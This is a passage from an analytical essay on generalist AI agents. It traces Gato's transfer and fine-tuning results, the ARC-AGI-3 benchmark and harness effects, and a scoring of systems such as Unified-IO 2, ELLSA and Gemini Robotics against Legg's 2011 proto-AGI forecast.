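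The average over domains is the better summary of breadth, because adding more levels of the same kind cannot raise it. Reed and colleagues used it to compare networks of different sizes. But no average shows what kinds of mistakes an agent makes. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten agents on 1,000 cases that involved judging space, planning and moving objects. Agents with similar average errors in geometry misjudged scale and shape in different ways.

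### What breadth cost

Reed and colleagues trained three versions of Gato, with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion weights. The larger versions scored higher after processing the same number of tokens. This suggests that Gato's size limited its performance, but three sizes can't show how far the improvement would continue.

"A Generalist Agent" also describes a network of Gato's full size trained only on the 51 standard Atari games. It beat the average person on 44 of them, whereas Gato reached that level on only 23. On the seven games where the Atari-only network fell short, the specialist agents that made the recordings were also worse than the average person, so 44 was about the most an imitator could be expected to reach. A network of this size can therefore learn nearly everything it could from the Atari recordings, but Gato did not when it also had to learn hundreds of other tasks.

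Gato probably did worse than the Atari-only network for two reasons. Different tasks may need different values for the same weights, which would be a real drawback of training one network on many tasks. Gato also spent less of its training on these games. If both networks trained for equally long, the Atari-only one got about ten times as much training on them. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects, so the 21-game difference shows the effect of breadth in this training run and could differ in another.

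A narrower agent with 79 million weights, a fifteenth of Gato's size, succeeded in 96.6% of its attempts across 50 tasks after training only on Meta-World. It did not receive the extra information about the simulated objects that Gato did.

Later work suggests that one agent can learn many similar tasks without losing skill. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) describes ScaleZero, a single model that learnt 26 Atari games through reinforcement learning. Its mean normalised score was higher than that of 26 separate models each trained on one game. However, a few very high scores can raise a mean, and ScaleZero did not also have to learn conversation or robot control, so the result doesn't show how much, if at all, Gato's much wider mix of tasks reduced its performance.

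### Starting from a pretrained model

Gato learnt language, vision and control together, from scratch. Most later generalist agents start from a multimodal model, a network already trained on huge amounts of text and images, and then learn to act.

Szot and colleagues built GEA this way, starting with a model of 7 billion weights. They trained it to imitate 2.2 million recordings of successful attempts at tasks in robotics, games, navigation and phone apps, compared with 63 million recordings in Gato's control data. They then used reinforcement learning in three of the domains so that GEA could practise recovering from its own mistakes, which expert recordings rarely show. Its success rate rose from 60.5% to 82.5% at picking up objects in a simulated house, and from 15.5% to 50% at planning household tasks.

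They also trained smaller networks to find out which parts of the method mattered:

| Training | Picking up objects | Robot arm instructions | Procgen games | Phone apps | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, then all domains | 57.0% | 48.0% | 24.5% | 50.5% | 84.7% |
| Pretrained, then one domain | 54.5% | 35.5% | 23.7% | 48.9% | 82.1% |
| No pretraining, all domains | 9.0% | 0.0% | 7.4% | 14.1% | 44.4% |

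Pretraining greatly improved results in every domain. Training on all the domains together also gave better results than training on one, but four of the five gains are under three points. When Szot and colleagues repeated a training run with different random starting points, the results typically varied by one to three points, so only the gain on robot arm instructions is clearly larger than chance. The safest conclusion is that training on all the domains together did no harm here.

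It can still do harm in a pretrained model. GEA's Atari score fell from 40.3% to 32.7% after reinforcement learning that did not include Atari. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *OmniActor* that mixing recordings of screen control and robot control made an agent worse. The two kinds of data called for similar changes to the network's early layers, which process images and instructions, but different changes to its later layers, which produce actions. When they gave each kind of task its own later layers, the combined agent beat agents trained on one kind alone. However, this agent is less unified than Gato because the software has to be told which kind of task it is handling.

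Developers have also simplified the way agents produce actions. In *SIMA 2*, SIMA Team (2025) trained a small version of Google's Gemini model to play three-dimensional games by writing its keyboard and mouse commands as text. They found it crucial to mix the recordings of play with Gemini's ordinary training data so that the model could still converse and reason. *Game-TARS* (2025) describes another keyboard-and-mouse agent, whose additional training alone covered more than 500 billion tokens, about as many as Gato's entire training.

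Writing actions as text can work for robots too. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) trained an ordinary vision-language model on 1,000 demonstrations of two simulated robot arms handling a gift box. The model succeeded in 56% of attempts, compared with 59% for a model designed for robots. They expect robots with many more motors, such as humanoids, to need a more compact format, because writing out every movement would take too long.

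Gato's designers kept it small for the same reason, and slowness still lowers larger models' scores in games that don't wait for them. Luo and colleagues report scores on four sets of games. When each game paused while the model chose its next move, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 52 points and a game-playing model with 8 billion weights averaged about 34. When the games kept running, GPT-5.6 Sol fell to 17.6 and the smaller model only to 29.5.

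## Testing whether an agent can solve problems it was not trained on

Gato's scores on its training tasks show how well it learnt to copy demonstrations. Legg's forecast also called for solving novel problems, and testing this requires tasks the agent has never practised. How much a success proves depends on how new the task is and how much help the agent gets.

### Degrees of novelty

Take a robot arm that has learnt to stack a red block on a blue one. Its testers could make the problem new to different degrees:

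| What is new | Example | Test of Gato |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | The same blocks lie elsewhere on the table | Ordinary stacking tests |
| Objects | The blocks have unfamiliar shapes | Stacking with five unseen sets of blocks |
| Goal | The arm must put blue on green | Blue-on-green stacking |
| Task in a familiar domain | The arm must fit a ring over a peg | Four held-out tasks |
| Domain | The network must play a card game | No direct test |

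How novel a problem is depends on the agent's training as well as on the problem itself. A new card game would be in a familiar domain for a network that had already learnt other card games.

An agent may solve a new problem immediately, using the instructions and what it can see, or it may need to learn in context or through fine-tuning. An immediate solution is too much to expect when a game hides its rules, since people would have to experiment too. Fine-tuning gives the agent a lot of help, because someone has to notice that it is failing, collect demonstrations and run the training.

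The strict reading of Legg's forecast, which is the more natural one, requires the system to solve a new problem without fine-tuning. The problem should also involve a new goal or task, since new positions and shapes only vary a problem the system was trained on.

### Gato's four held-out tasks

Reed and colleagues trained Gato without any data from four tasks, each from a different domain. In cartpole swing-up, the agent moves a cart to swing a hanging pole upright. In Meta-World's assembly task, a simulated arm fits a ring over a peg. The other two were a DM Lab task in which the agent forages for apples in a 3D world and the Atari game Boxing.

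Each comparison required a newly trained network, so to save computing power they used the version with 364 million weights, about a third of Gato's full size. They prepared four kinds of network:

- one pretrained on all the remaining data;
- one pretrained only on data from the same domain as the held-out task;
- one pretrained only on text and images, with no control data;
- one with random weights and no pretraining.

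They then fine-tuned each network on a limited number of demonstrations of the held-out task and measured its performance.

| Held-out task | Effect of adding other domains to same-domain data | Effect of pretraining on text and images alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swing-up | Better | None |
| Assembly | Slightly better | Worse than no pretraining |
| Foraging | None; same-domain data already gave nearly the maximum reward of 19 | Better than no pretraining |
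| Boxing | No benefit from any pretraining | No benefit |

On Boxing, the network with random weights seemed to do better than every pretrained one, including the one trained on other Atari games. Reed and colleagues suggest that Boxing looks too different from the rest of the data. Earlier researchers also found transfer between Atari games difficult, because the games differ in controls and strategy as well as appearance.

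The network pretrained on text and images came closest to being tested in a new domain, because it had never controlled anything. Its pretraining helped on the foraging task, made no difference on two others and hurt performance on the fourth. It may have helped with foraging because DM Lab's images look fairly natural, so the network could draw on its practice at captioning photographs.

Four tasks are too few to support a general conclusion, and the scoring was generous. Oliver Sourbut, in *Gato's Generalisation* (2022), points out that the researchers tested each network repeatedly during fine-tuning and reported its best smoothed score. A user could find that best point only by running the same tests. The researchers scored all four kinds of network this way, so the absolute scores are more doubtful than the ranking.

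### Why Gato needed fine-tuning

Ideally, Gato would have learnt a new task from a demonstration in its prompt, but it could attend to only 1,024 tokens at once. The real robot arm's two cameras produce 128 image tokens at every step, and an attempt lasts 400 steps, so a full demonstration contains at least 51,200 tokens. Gato's context covers less than half a second of a 20-second attempt.

Lengthening Gato's context would have required much more computation, because a transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones. A context 50 times as long needs about 2,500 times as many comparisons. Reed and colleagues tried prompting Gato with demonstrations in new environments, but in early tests it did not perform significantly better than without them. They therefore turned to fine-tuning, and their results gave no good evidence that Gato could learn new control tasks in context.

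### New shapes and a new goal for the robot

Gato could stack unfamiliar shapes without fine-tuning. Its training data excluded five sets of blocks, and it made 200 attempts at stacking each on a real robot. On three of the sets it succeeded in 24.5%, 50.5% and 66.5% of attempts, compared with 23%, 39.3% and 66% for an agent trained only to stack. Overall the two performed comparably, so training on other tasks neither harmed nor clearly improved Gato's stacking.

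Fine-tuning on demonstrations with the test shapes raised Gato's success rate further. With ten demonstrations, Gato matched the "expert" that had produced them, and with 100 or 1,000 it did better, though the expert had practised only on the training shapes. In simulation, larger versions of Gato generally needed fewer demonstrations, and the smallest, with 79 million weights, did clearly worse.

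The blue-on-green test changed the goal from the one in Gato's robot data, where the arm always put a red block on a blue one. The researchers used a 3D mouse to guide the real arm through 500 demonstrations of putting blue on green, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes. After fine-tuning on these and some simulated demonstrations, Gato succeeded in 60% of attempts. A network trained from scratch on the new task succeeded in one of 200 attempts (0.5%). It usually moved towards the blue block but almost never completed a stable stack.

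The gap between 60% and 0.5% shows that pretraining helped enormously, but it doesn't show which part of the pretraining helped. A network pretrained only on stacking red blocks on blue ones would also have learnt to grip and place a block, and the researchers did not report how well such a network would have learnt the new goal.

### Was Gato more than a folder of specialists?

A dispute centred on this gap in the evidence began within days of Gato's publication. Sourbut argued that Gato was "no more general than the collection of experts" it had learnt to imitate. He guessed that the network recognised each domain from distinctive features of its tokens and then used skills stored largely separately. If so, Gato's single set of weights would contain something like the "big switch statement" that worried AGI researchers.

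Sourbut also compared Gato with DQN, an earlier DeepMind system that learnt Atari games by trial and error. DQN used little more than a million weights per game, about a thousandth of Gato's total, and a quarter of the playing experience of the agents Gato learnt from. But DQN needed a separate network for every game, so the comparison shows only that Gato was an inefficient way to play Atari, and its designers were not aiming for efficiency at Atari.

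The machine-learning researcher who writes as nostalgebraist compared Gato to a cloud drive full of specialist models. Prompting Gato was like picking a file from the drive, and both Gato and the specialists needed fine-tuning for a new task. An engineer could skip training Gato and fine-tune the specialist closest to the new task. That specialist would usually be smaller than Gato and cheaper to run. Nostalgebraist added that even a weak AGI should be able to arrange its own fine-tuning.

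Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, replied that the folder often wouldn't exist. The demonstrations might come from people, from a search program too slow to use in practice, or from agents whose owners had deleted them and kept only the recordings. A robot's teacher might have learnt in a simulator that gave it exact information about every object, which a real robot lacks. An imitator can learn from all these sources.

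Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, agreed that Gato was about what he had expected. He would have been surprised to see much transfer in such a small network trained on so few tasks. But he expected that transfer would increase with more weights, tasks and training, and that a network that could use one skill to learn another would then outperform any collection of specialist networks.

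Sourbut and nostalgebraist had the better argument about Gato itself. Gwern's examples show that imitation can be useful when there are no specialists to use instead, but they don't show that the imitator generalises. Kokotajlo was mainly making a prediction about larger systems, and experiments could test that prediction.

A decisive experiment would compare a broad agent with a narrow one trained only on tasks close to the target, giving both the same amount of compute. It would also include the nearest existing specialist agent. Outsiders would choose dozens of held-out tasks from several domains, and every agent would get the same demonstrations. The researchers would then repeat the comparison with larger networks. If the broad agent's advantage grew with network size, Kokotajlo would be right. If the narrow agent kept winning, engineers would have little reason to train the broad one.

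Sourbut also suggested looking inside the network for signs of switching, such as early layers that identify the task. Reed and colleagues found that activity halfway through Gato formed clusters by task, and that the held-out cartpole task fell beside a related one. But this kind of evidence is harder to interpret, because a network that shared skills between tasks would also need to tell them apart.

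### Transfer in larger agents

Later robot experiments support parts of both arguments. Google DeepMind published RoboCat, which it built on Gato's design, in 2023. The first version succeeded in 36% of attempts at unseen tasks after 500 demonstrations of each. A later version, trained on a wider variety of tasks, reached 74% on the same tasks. This fits Kokotajlo's prediction, but the extra training was all in robotics, so it was closely related to the test.

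The Open X-Embodiment project, also from 2023, pooled recordings from 22 kinds of robot. For robots that already had plenty of data, a small network gained nothing from the pooled recordings, but a network with 55 billion weights, pretrained on text and images from the web, did benefit. When tested on skills that appeared only in another robot's recordings, the larger network succeeded about three times as often as a counterpart trained without the pooled data.

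Pretraining on text and images did little for Gato but helped GEA greatly, though mixing control domains added little. Transfer became stronger in larger agents, as Kokotajlo expected, but nostalgebraist's point that related data helps most has also held up.

### Unfamiliar homes and 3D worlds

In 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence tested its model π0.5 in homes that were not in its training data. A wheeled robot with two arms had to do chores such as putting dishes in a sink and clothes in a laundry basket. The company also varied the number of homes in the training data. When trained on about a hundred homes, the model did roughly as well in unfamiliar rooms as a version trained in those rooms.

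The tests scored progress through each chore and had no human baseline, but anyone who can tidy a room would presumably score close to 100%. Leakage is a smaller worry than in a published benchmark, since the developers know which homes their robots have visited. But the tests combined new surroundings and objects with familiar chores, and a robot that can clear dishes in any kitchen may still be unable to learn a chore nobody has shown it.

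SIMA 2, Google DeepMind's Gemini-based game player, was tested in less familiar settings. Its developers kept two games out of its training: ASKA, in which the player builds a Viking settlement, and a research version of Minecraft. SIMA 2 followed instructions better than its predecessor in both games. It could also act in worlds that another model, Genie 3, had just generated, so they could not have been in its training data.

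Minecraft is a poor test of novelty for an agent built on a model trained on web text. The web is full of advice on how to play it, so the model can know what a pickaxe is for before it sees the game. The developers let SIMA 2 practise in ASKA, with Gemini setting the tasks and judging the results, and it improved without human demonstrations. This partly meets nostalgebraist's requirement that an AGI arrange its own fine-tuning, although engineers set up the process.

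### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, an ARC Prize Foundation benchmark released in March 2026, avoids the problem of prior knowledge by using games that resemble no published ones (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). At each turn, the agent sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and presses a key or selects a cell. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures, and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, gravity and the intentions of other characters.

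The designers checked that the games also differed from one another. They treated two games as too similar if a single program that solved both was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. They also aimed for levels that random play would beat less than once in 10,000 attempts, but allowed easier introductory levels. The benchmark has 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private games for a competition.

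The score measures how efficiently an agent learns. If people need *h* actions to complete a level and the agent needs *a*, its score for the level is:

level score = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)<sup>2</sup>

An agent that takes twice as many actions as people therefore gets 25%. The test stops an agent that takes more than five times as many, so the agent loses at most 4% of the marks for that level by being stopped. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5. Suppose an agent matches people on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or 47%.

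The human baseline comes from 486 members of the public, who played in 90-minute sessions at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and *h* is roughly the median number of actions taken by those who completed the level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says that people and models got the same information, and that neither was told which test they were taking.

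The foundation states that humans can solve 100% of the games, but it kept a game if at least two of the ten people completed every level, so a typical person might well fail some of them. An AI that scores 100% has matched the efficiency of the people who succeeded, which is a higher standard than the average performance of everyone who tried.

### From under 1% to nearly 100%

| Model | Software | Score |
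|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | Standard | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | OpenAI's memory features | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | OpenAI's memory features | 100% |

The early models often learnt something true about a game but misused it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which draws on 160 recorded games, describes cases where a model correctly worked out the immediate effect of an action but misunderstood the game as a whole. In other cases, a model kept a wrong idea or abandoned a correct one.

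GPT-6 Astra kept much better track of the rules. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it invented a compact notation for each game. In one game, the note "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" recorded planned changes to two coloured mechanisms. In a separate test that allowed it to run code, it wrote its own maze solver, then added programs to handle fights and moving guards. With OpenAI's memory features, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. Its best run cost about $340 per game, compared with about $13 for a person's attempt.

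Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, considered progress twice as fast as he had predicted and moved his forecast of AGI to an earlier date.

Astra's two scores differ because they were obtained with different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the test. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the second also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. With the second harness, Astra scored 96.7% even at its lowest reasoning setting. The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models under equal conditions, but the second is arguably fairer for comparing AI with people, who remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

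Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, both with the standard harness. But the article's title overstates the harness's role. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes adding the same kinds of memory feature to GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's standard scores were 7.8% on the semi-private games and 13.3% on the public ones, so tripling either gives 40% at most. Astra, the newer model, must account for much of the gap between that and 99.9%.

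Earlier models may have struggled partly because they had trouble seeing the grid. *DiG-bench* (2026), a benchmark of text-based games, imitated five public ARC-AGI-3 games using short strings of text. In these versions, people no longer needed fewer steps than AI. The text versions could not reproduce all the spatial puzzles, so this result is only suggestive.

The ARC Prize Foundation argues that perception was not the obstacle, because older models could solve some of the games with a specially designed harness from Duke University. However, that harness let models use code to extract information from earlier turns, which could have compensated for poor perception.

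### Could the games have leaked?

Scores on the public games are weak evidence that an agent can solve novel problems. The ARC Prize Foundation has published a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves, and anyone can study the games before designing an agent. Its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an agent called Tycho at 100%.

In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a harness that has models write each game's rules as a program and test the program against what happens in the game. They also used another model to rerun games that scored below 80 and kept the better result, which helped them reach about 99%.

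A harness can also help an agent on one game but not on another. With the Duke harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

The semi-private games are safer because nobody has published them. Testing a commercial model on them still carries a small risk of leakage, because the games must be sent to its developer's servers. The competition avoids this risk by using the fully private games and requiring systems to run offline. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56% in results released on 4 December. But competitors can design their systems specifically for ARC-AGI-3, so that score is weaker evidence of general ability than a score from a general-purpose model.

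Even when the test games are secret, a developer can train a model on thousands of invented games of the same type. The foundation believes that developers did something similar, deliberately or not, with the two earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks, which used static puzzles. While solving one of these puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly referred to the colours that the benchmark assigns to numbers, although the prompt had not mentioned them. The foundation made the private ARC-AGI-3 games different from the public ones to make such training less useful, but it cannot inspect what companies train on.

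In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), a frequent critic of claims about AI, calls Astra impressive but questions how robustly it can work out rules. He also expects it to struggle with open-ended tasks in the real world. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and does not claim that Astra is AGI.

Each private game was a new task in a familiar domain if Astra's training included many similar games, and closer to a new domain if it did not. Either way, Astra learnt the rules in context, without changing its weights. Gato's researchers had hoped for this in 2022 but could not achieve it with a context of 1,024 tokens.

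## Which systems met the 2011 forecast, and when

No known system met all eight conditions in Legg's forecast by his deadline at the end of 2019. Working out the rules of an unfamiliar game satisfies only one of them. Gato, which some readers credit with fulfilling the forecast in 2022, could not process sound. The first systems with a good claim to meeting all eight conditions, on the lenient readings, appeared in 2025.

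### What existed at the deadline

In 2019, the system closest to Legg's description was probably MultiModel, which was already two years old. Kaiser, Gomez and colleagues trained this one network on eight tasks (*One Model To Learn Them All*, 2017). It transcribed speech, labelled photographs, captioned photographs, analysed the grammar of English sentences, and translated in both directions between English and German and between English and French. Small sub-networks converted text, images and sound into a common format, and the tasks shared the rest of the weights. A command such as "To-English" selected the task.

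MultiModel was weak at speech. It correctly predicted 41% of the word fragments in speech transcripts, compared with 23% for a version trained on speech alone. It may have predicted some fragments from the words before them, as a language model does, so even 41% could overstate how well it recognized the speech. It did better with photographs, where the right label was among its top five predictions 86% of the time, compared with 95% for the best specialist system at the time. But MultiModel could not control a body, so it fails the movement condition under any interpretation.

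Other researchers had built systems that learnt to move and play games, but these could not hear or hold a conversation. Reed and colleagues list several among the work that led to Gato. By 2019, single networks had learnt many Atari games or many 3D levels, and a policy from 2018 could control robot arms of different designs, including a real one. Most game and robot agents still needed a separate set of weights for each task. Language models could write fluent paragraphs but could not see, hear or move anything.

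When the eight years were up, one person in an online discussion of the forecast replied to a question about progress that rudimentary learnt versions of each ability existed separately, but that nobody seemed to have tried to combine them all. The published record supports this. In 2022, Reed and colleagues still knew of no earlier report of a single modern transformer trained on hundreds of vision, language and control tasks.

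### Does Gato qualify?

Another participant in the discussion later wrote that Gato seemed to qualify and was surprisingly close to the prediction. There is a good case for this. One set of weights had learnt all of Gato's abilities, and fine-tuning could add new tasks, so on the lenient readings Gato meets seven of the eight conditions.

The remaining condition concerns sound. Gato trained on 16 control datasets and eight datasets of text and images, none of which contained audio. A sound recording is a series of numbers, so engineers could have fed one to Gato in the format it used for joint angles. But Gato had never learnt to interpret audio, and it could attend to only 1,024 tokens at once. At 16,000 measurements a second, a common rate for speech, those tokens would cover about 0.06 seconds of sound. Gato therefore fails the sound condition on both the lenient and the strict reading.

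The system that Reed and colleagues published did not include a speech recogniser. It would have been easy to connect a separately trained one that passed its transcripts to Gato, and the combination might have met the lenient conditions.

Gato also fails to meet the forecast on several strict readings, because it conversed poorly and needed fine-tuning to learn a new goal. Its captions were also uneven. Its three captions for one picture described a group of people next to a big horse, one horse lying on the ground, and two horses lying on their sides.

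Gato is better dated to 12 May 2022, when DeepMind released the preprint, than to November 2022, when the journal version appeared. The preprint already described the system and its results, so anyone could have checked Gato against Legg's list from May, 2.4 years after the deadline. People who discuss the forecast sometimes use the November date and call Gato three years late.

### Unified-IO 2 and the addition of sound

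The next important candidate is Unified-IO 2, from December 2023. Lu, Clark and colleagues (2023) call it the first model of its kind that can both take in and produce images, text, audio and actions. They trained it on text, images, video and a million recordings of agents at work, then on 220 narrower tasks. The largest version has 6.8 billion weights.

Unified-IO 2 handles sound much as it handles pictures. It converts up to 4.08 seconds of audio into a spectrogram, an image that shows how strong each pitch is at each moment. A network already trained on audio turns the spectrogram into a list of features, which the main transformer processes together with the text and images. The model chose the right category for 47.7% of clips on one test of everyday sounds, and for 89.3% on an easier test. This meets the lenient reading of "basic sound processing" but not the strict one, which requires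 the model to recognise ordinary speech. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) note in *End-to-end Listen, Look, Speak and Act* that Unified-IO 2 lacks support for speech.

Movement is harder to score. Lu and colleagues tested the model on VIMA-Bench, in which a simulated robot arm follows instructions that mix words and pictures. It succeeded in 56.3% of attempts, compared with 42.5% for a policy similar to Gato that also worked from images. But the model only chooses ready-made moves such as "pick" and "place" and specifies where to make them, and the simulator's code moves the arm. Choosing moves this way is like choosing "left" in Pac-Man, which doesn't count as movement control even on the lenient reading.

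Lu and colleagues also trained the model on recordings of robots under continuous control, so it may have learnt to produce movements itself. The VIMA-Bench score can't show whether it did, so the fairest entry for movement is "not shown". A scorer who accepts ready-made moves would conclude that the first proto-AGI arrived in December 2023, four years later than forecast.

### Systems that hear and move

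By 2025 many models could handle speech and many could control robots, but few could do both. Wang and colleagues divide these models into "talkers", which can see and converse but not act, and "doers", which can act but are "deaf" and "mute". The doers are mostly vision-language-action models, which learn to control robots after pretraining on text and images. Such a robot normally needs a separate speech recogniser to take spoken orders.

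*VLAS* (2025) describes an early exception from February 2025, a model that takes spoken instructions directly and controls a robot that handles objects. It outputs only actions, but under the lenient reading of language, following simple commands is enough. There is therefore a good case that VLAS has all four basic abilities, 5.1 years after Legg's deadline.

A month later, Google DeepMind revealed a different kind of candidate. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose model, could control robots without any fine-tuning on robot actions, either by writing code for the robot or by learning from a few demonstrations placed in its input. Gemini 2.0 also accepted audio, so one set of weights may already have had every ability on Legg's list. The main doubt is again about movement, because a program that controls a robot usually relies on ready-made functions to move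 it. The demonstrations are better evidence because they let the model learn a movement in context.

Wang and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence that a single system meets the lenient conditions. Their model, ELLSA, dates from October 2025. Its two main parts are a "speech expert" for speech and text and an "action expert" for images and movement. The researchers took two separately trained networks, linked them so that each could attend to information from the other, and trained them further as one model.

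ELLSA works in blocks of one second. In each block:

1. It takes in one second of sound and one video frame.
2. The speech expert produces eight text tokens, or a single token that stands for silence.
3. A speech synthesiser turns any text into one second of speech.
4. The action expert produces one second of robot movement.

ELLSA listens all the time, so a user can interrupt it. If the user asks where a black bowl is while ELLSA is putting it in a drawer, the right answer depends on whether the bowl is still on the table, in the gripper or already in the drawer. ELLSA can answer while the arm keeps moving, and it can stop the arm when the user says "Pause here". Wang and colleagues found that it performed about as well as specialist models on tests of speech and robot control. However, the robot tests were simulated, so ELLSA meets only the lenient reading of movement.

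Each of ELLSA's experts has its own weights, and only one expert is active at any moment. ELLSA still counts as having one set of weights, because the strict reading allows a network to send different tokens through different internal parts. A scorer who objects that the parts began as separate networks would have to count ELLSA as meeting the forecast only on the lenient reading.

Other robot models have used sound in narrower ways. *Audio-VLA* (2025) describes a model that listens to the sounds of contact as a robot handles objects, which can provide information a camera misses. "Sound processing" therefore shouldn't automatically mean speech. *OmniVinci* (2025) describes a model for images, sound and text that its developers fine-tuned to navigate buildings from spoken directions. The fine-tuned version did about as well as a similar model given the directions as text. But a network that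 needs a different version for each ability doesn't meet the strict reading of "one system".

Hearing was still not a standard feature of robot models in 2026. *Advancing Omnimodal Embodied Agents from Isolated Skills to Everyday Physical Autonomy* (2026) describes RoboOmni as a recent model that added speech input, and says that robot models in general still handled unfamiliar situations poorly. *iFLYTEK-Embodied-Omni Technical Report* (July 2026) lists speech as a planned addition.

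### Google DeepMind's division of labour

Google DeepMind has mostly put planning and movement in separate models. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report by its robotics team, illustrates the design with a request to pack a suitcase for a trip to London. The planning model, called ER 1.5, looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast and selects clothes to take. It then calls the action model as a tool, giving it an instruction such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The action model breaks this into movements of a few seconds each and controls the robot.

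The action model is a strong system in its own right. The same weights control a pair of small table-mounted arms, a pair of larger industrial arms and a humanoid. A robot can sometimes perform a task that only another type of robot had practised. The team also tested the model on 12 tasks whose instructions, objects and starting positions were not in its training data, such as hanging a blue hat on a hook or stamping a sheet of paper. It scored 0.70 on these tasks, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* page.

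That score gives credit for partial progress, so it isn't a 70% success rate. A robot earns 1 for hanging up the hat, 0.75 for trying and failing, and 0.5 for only grasping it. An average of 0.70 could come from many complete successes or many near misses. It is still good evidence that the model can attempt new tasks with fixed weights, which Gato could do only when the blocks had new shapes.

The pair's weak point on Legg's list is handling sound. The technical report mentions communication through audio, but its model card, a summary of a model's design and limits, gives only text and images as inputs for both models. The next planner, ER 2, does accept audio. Its model card lists text, images, video and audio as inputs and text as the only output (Google DeepMind, 2026). In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) present the model as a planner that uses tools better and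 can coordinate several robots.

Google DeepMind released ER 2 on 30 July 2026 together with new action models. *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of them controls a humanoid's whole body, although its dexterity still lags. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes this as control "from feet to fingertips". A smaller action model that runs on the robot itself takes in text, images and the positions of the robot's joints, according to the model card (Google DeepMind, 2026). It has no audio input. The newest action model, announced on 10 November in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026), is also a vision-language-action model.

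The technical reports and model cards show which abilities share weights:

| Model | Takes in | Produces | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiModel, June 2017 | Images, speech, text | Text, labels | Kaiser and colleagues |
| Gato, May 2022 | Images, text, sensor readings | Text, actions | Reed and colleagues |
| Unified-IO 2, December 2023 | Images, video, text, short sounds | Images, text, sounds, actions | Lu and colleagues |
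| Gemini Robotics 1.5 action model, October 2025 | Images, text | Actions, text | *Gemini Robotics 1.5* |
| ELLSA, October 2025 | Images, speech | Text, speech, actions | Wang and colleagues |
| ER 2 planner, July 2026 | Images, video, audio, text | Text | Google DeepMind |
| On-device action model, July 2026 | Images, text, joint positions | Actions | Google DeepMind |

By July 2026, Google DeepMind's planner and action models together had all four of Legg's basic abilities, but different networks handled hearing and movement. The models are a single system only if a model and the other models it calls count as one.

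### The completed scoring table

Each cell gives the verdict on the lenient reading, then on the strict one. The evidence for each column comes from the source named at the bottom.

| Condition | MultiModel, 2017 | Gato, 2022 | Unified-IO 2, 2023 | ELLSA, 2025 | Gemini Robotics 1.5 pair, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | Yes / not shown | Yes / not shown | Yes / yes | Yes / not shown | Yes / yes |
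| Sound | Yes / no | No / no | Yes / no | Yes / yes | Not shown / not shown |
| Movement | No / no | Yes / yes | Not shown / not shown | Yes / no | Yes / yes |
| Language | Yes / no | Yes / no | Yes / not shown | Yes / not shown | Yes / yes |
| Learning | Yes / yes | Yes / no | Yes / no | Yes / not shown | Yes / not shown |
| One system | Yes / yes | Yes / yes | Yes / yes | Yes / yes | Yes / no |
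| Range of simple problems | Yes / no | Yes / yes | Yes / yes | Yes / not shown | Yes / yes |
| Novel problems | Not shown / not shown | Yes / no | Yes / not shown | Yes / not shown | Yes / yes |
| **All eight** | **No / no** | **No / no** | **Not shown / no** | **Yes / no** | **Not shown / no** |
| Source | Kaiser and colleagues | Reed and colleagues | Lu and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | *Gemini Robotics 1.5* |

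Some of these entries are close calls. MultiModel's "yes" for sound is generous. Gato fails the strict reading of learning only because control software turned its speed commands for the arm into motor movements. Almost every robot uses such software, so few people would count this as a failure. The "yes" for novel problems in the last column depends on counting progress on unseen tasks as enough, and Google DeepMind's own staff designed those tasks.

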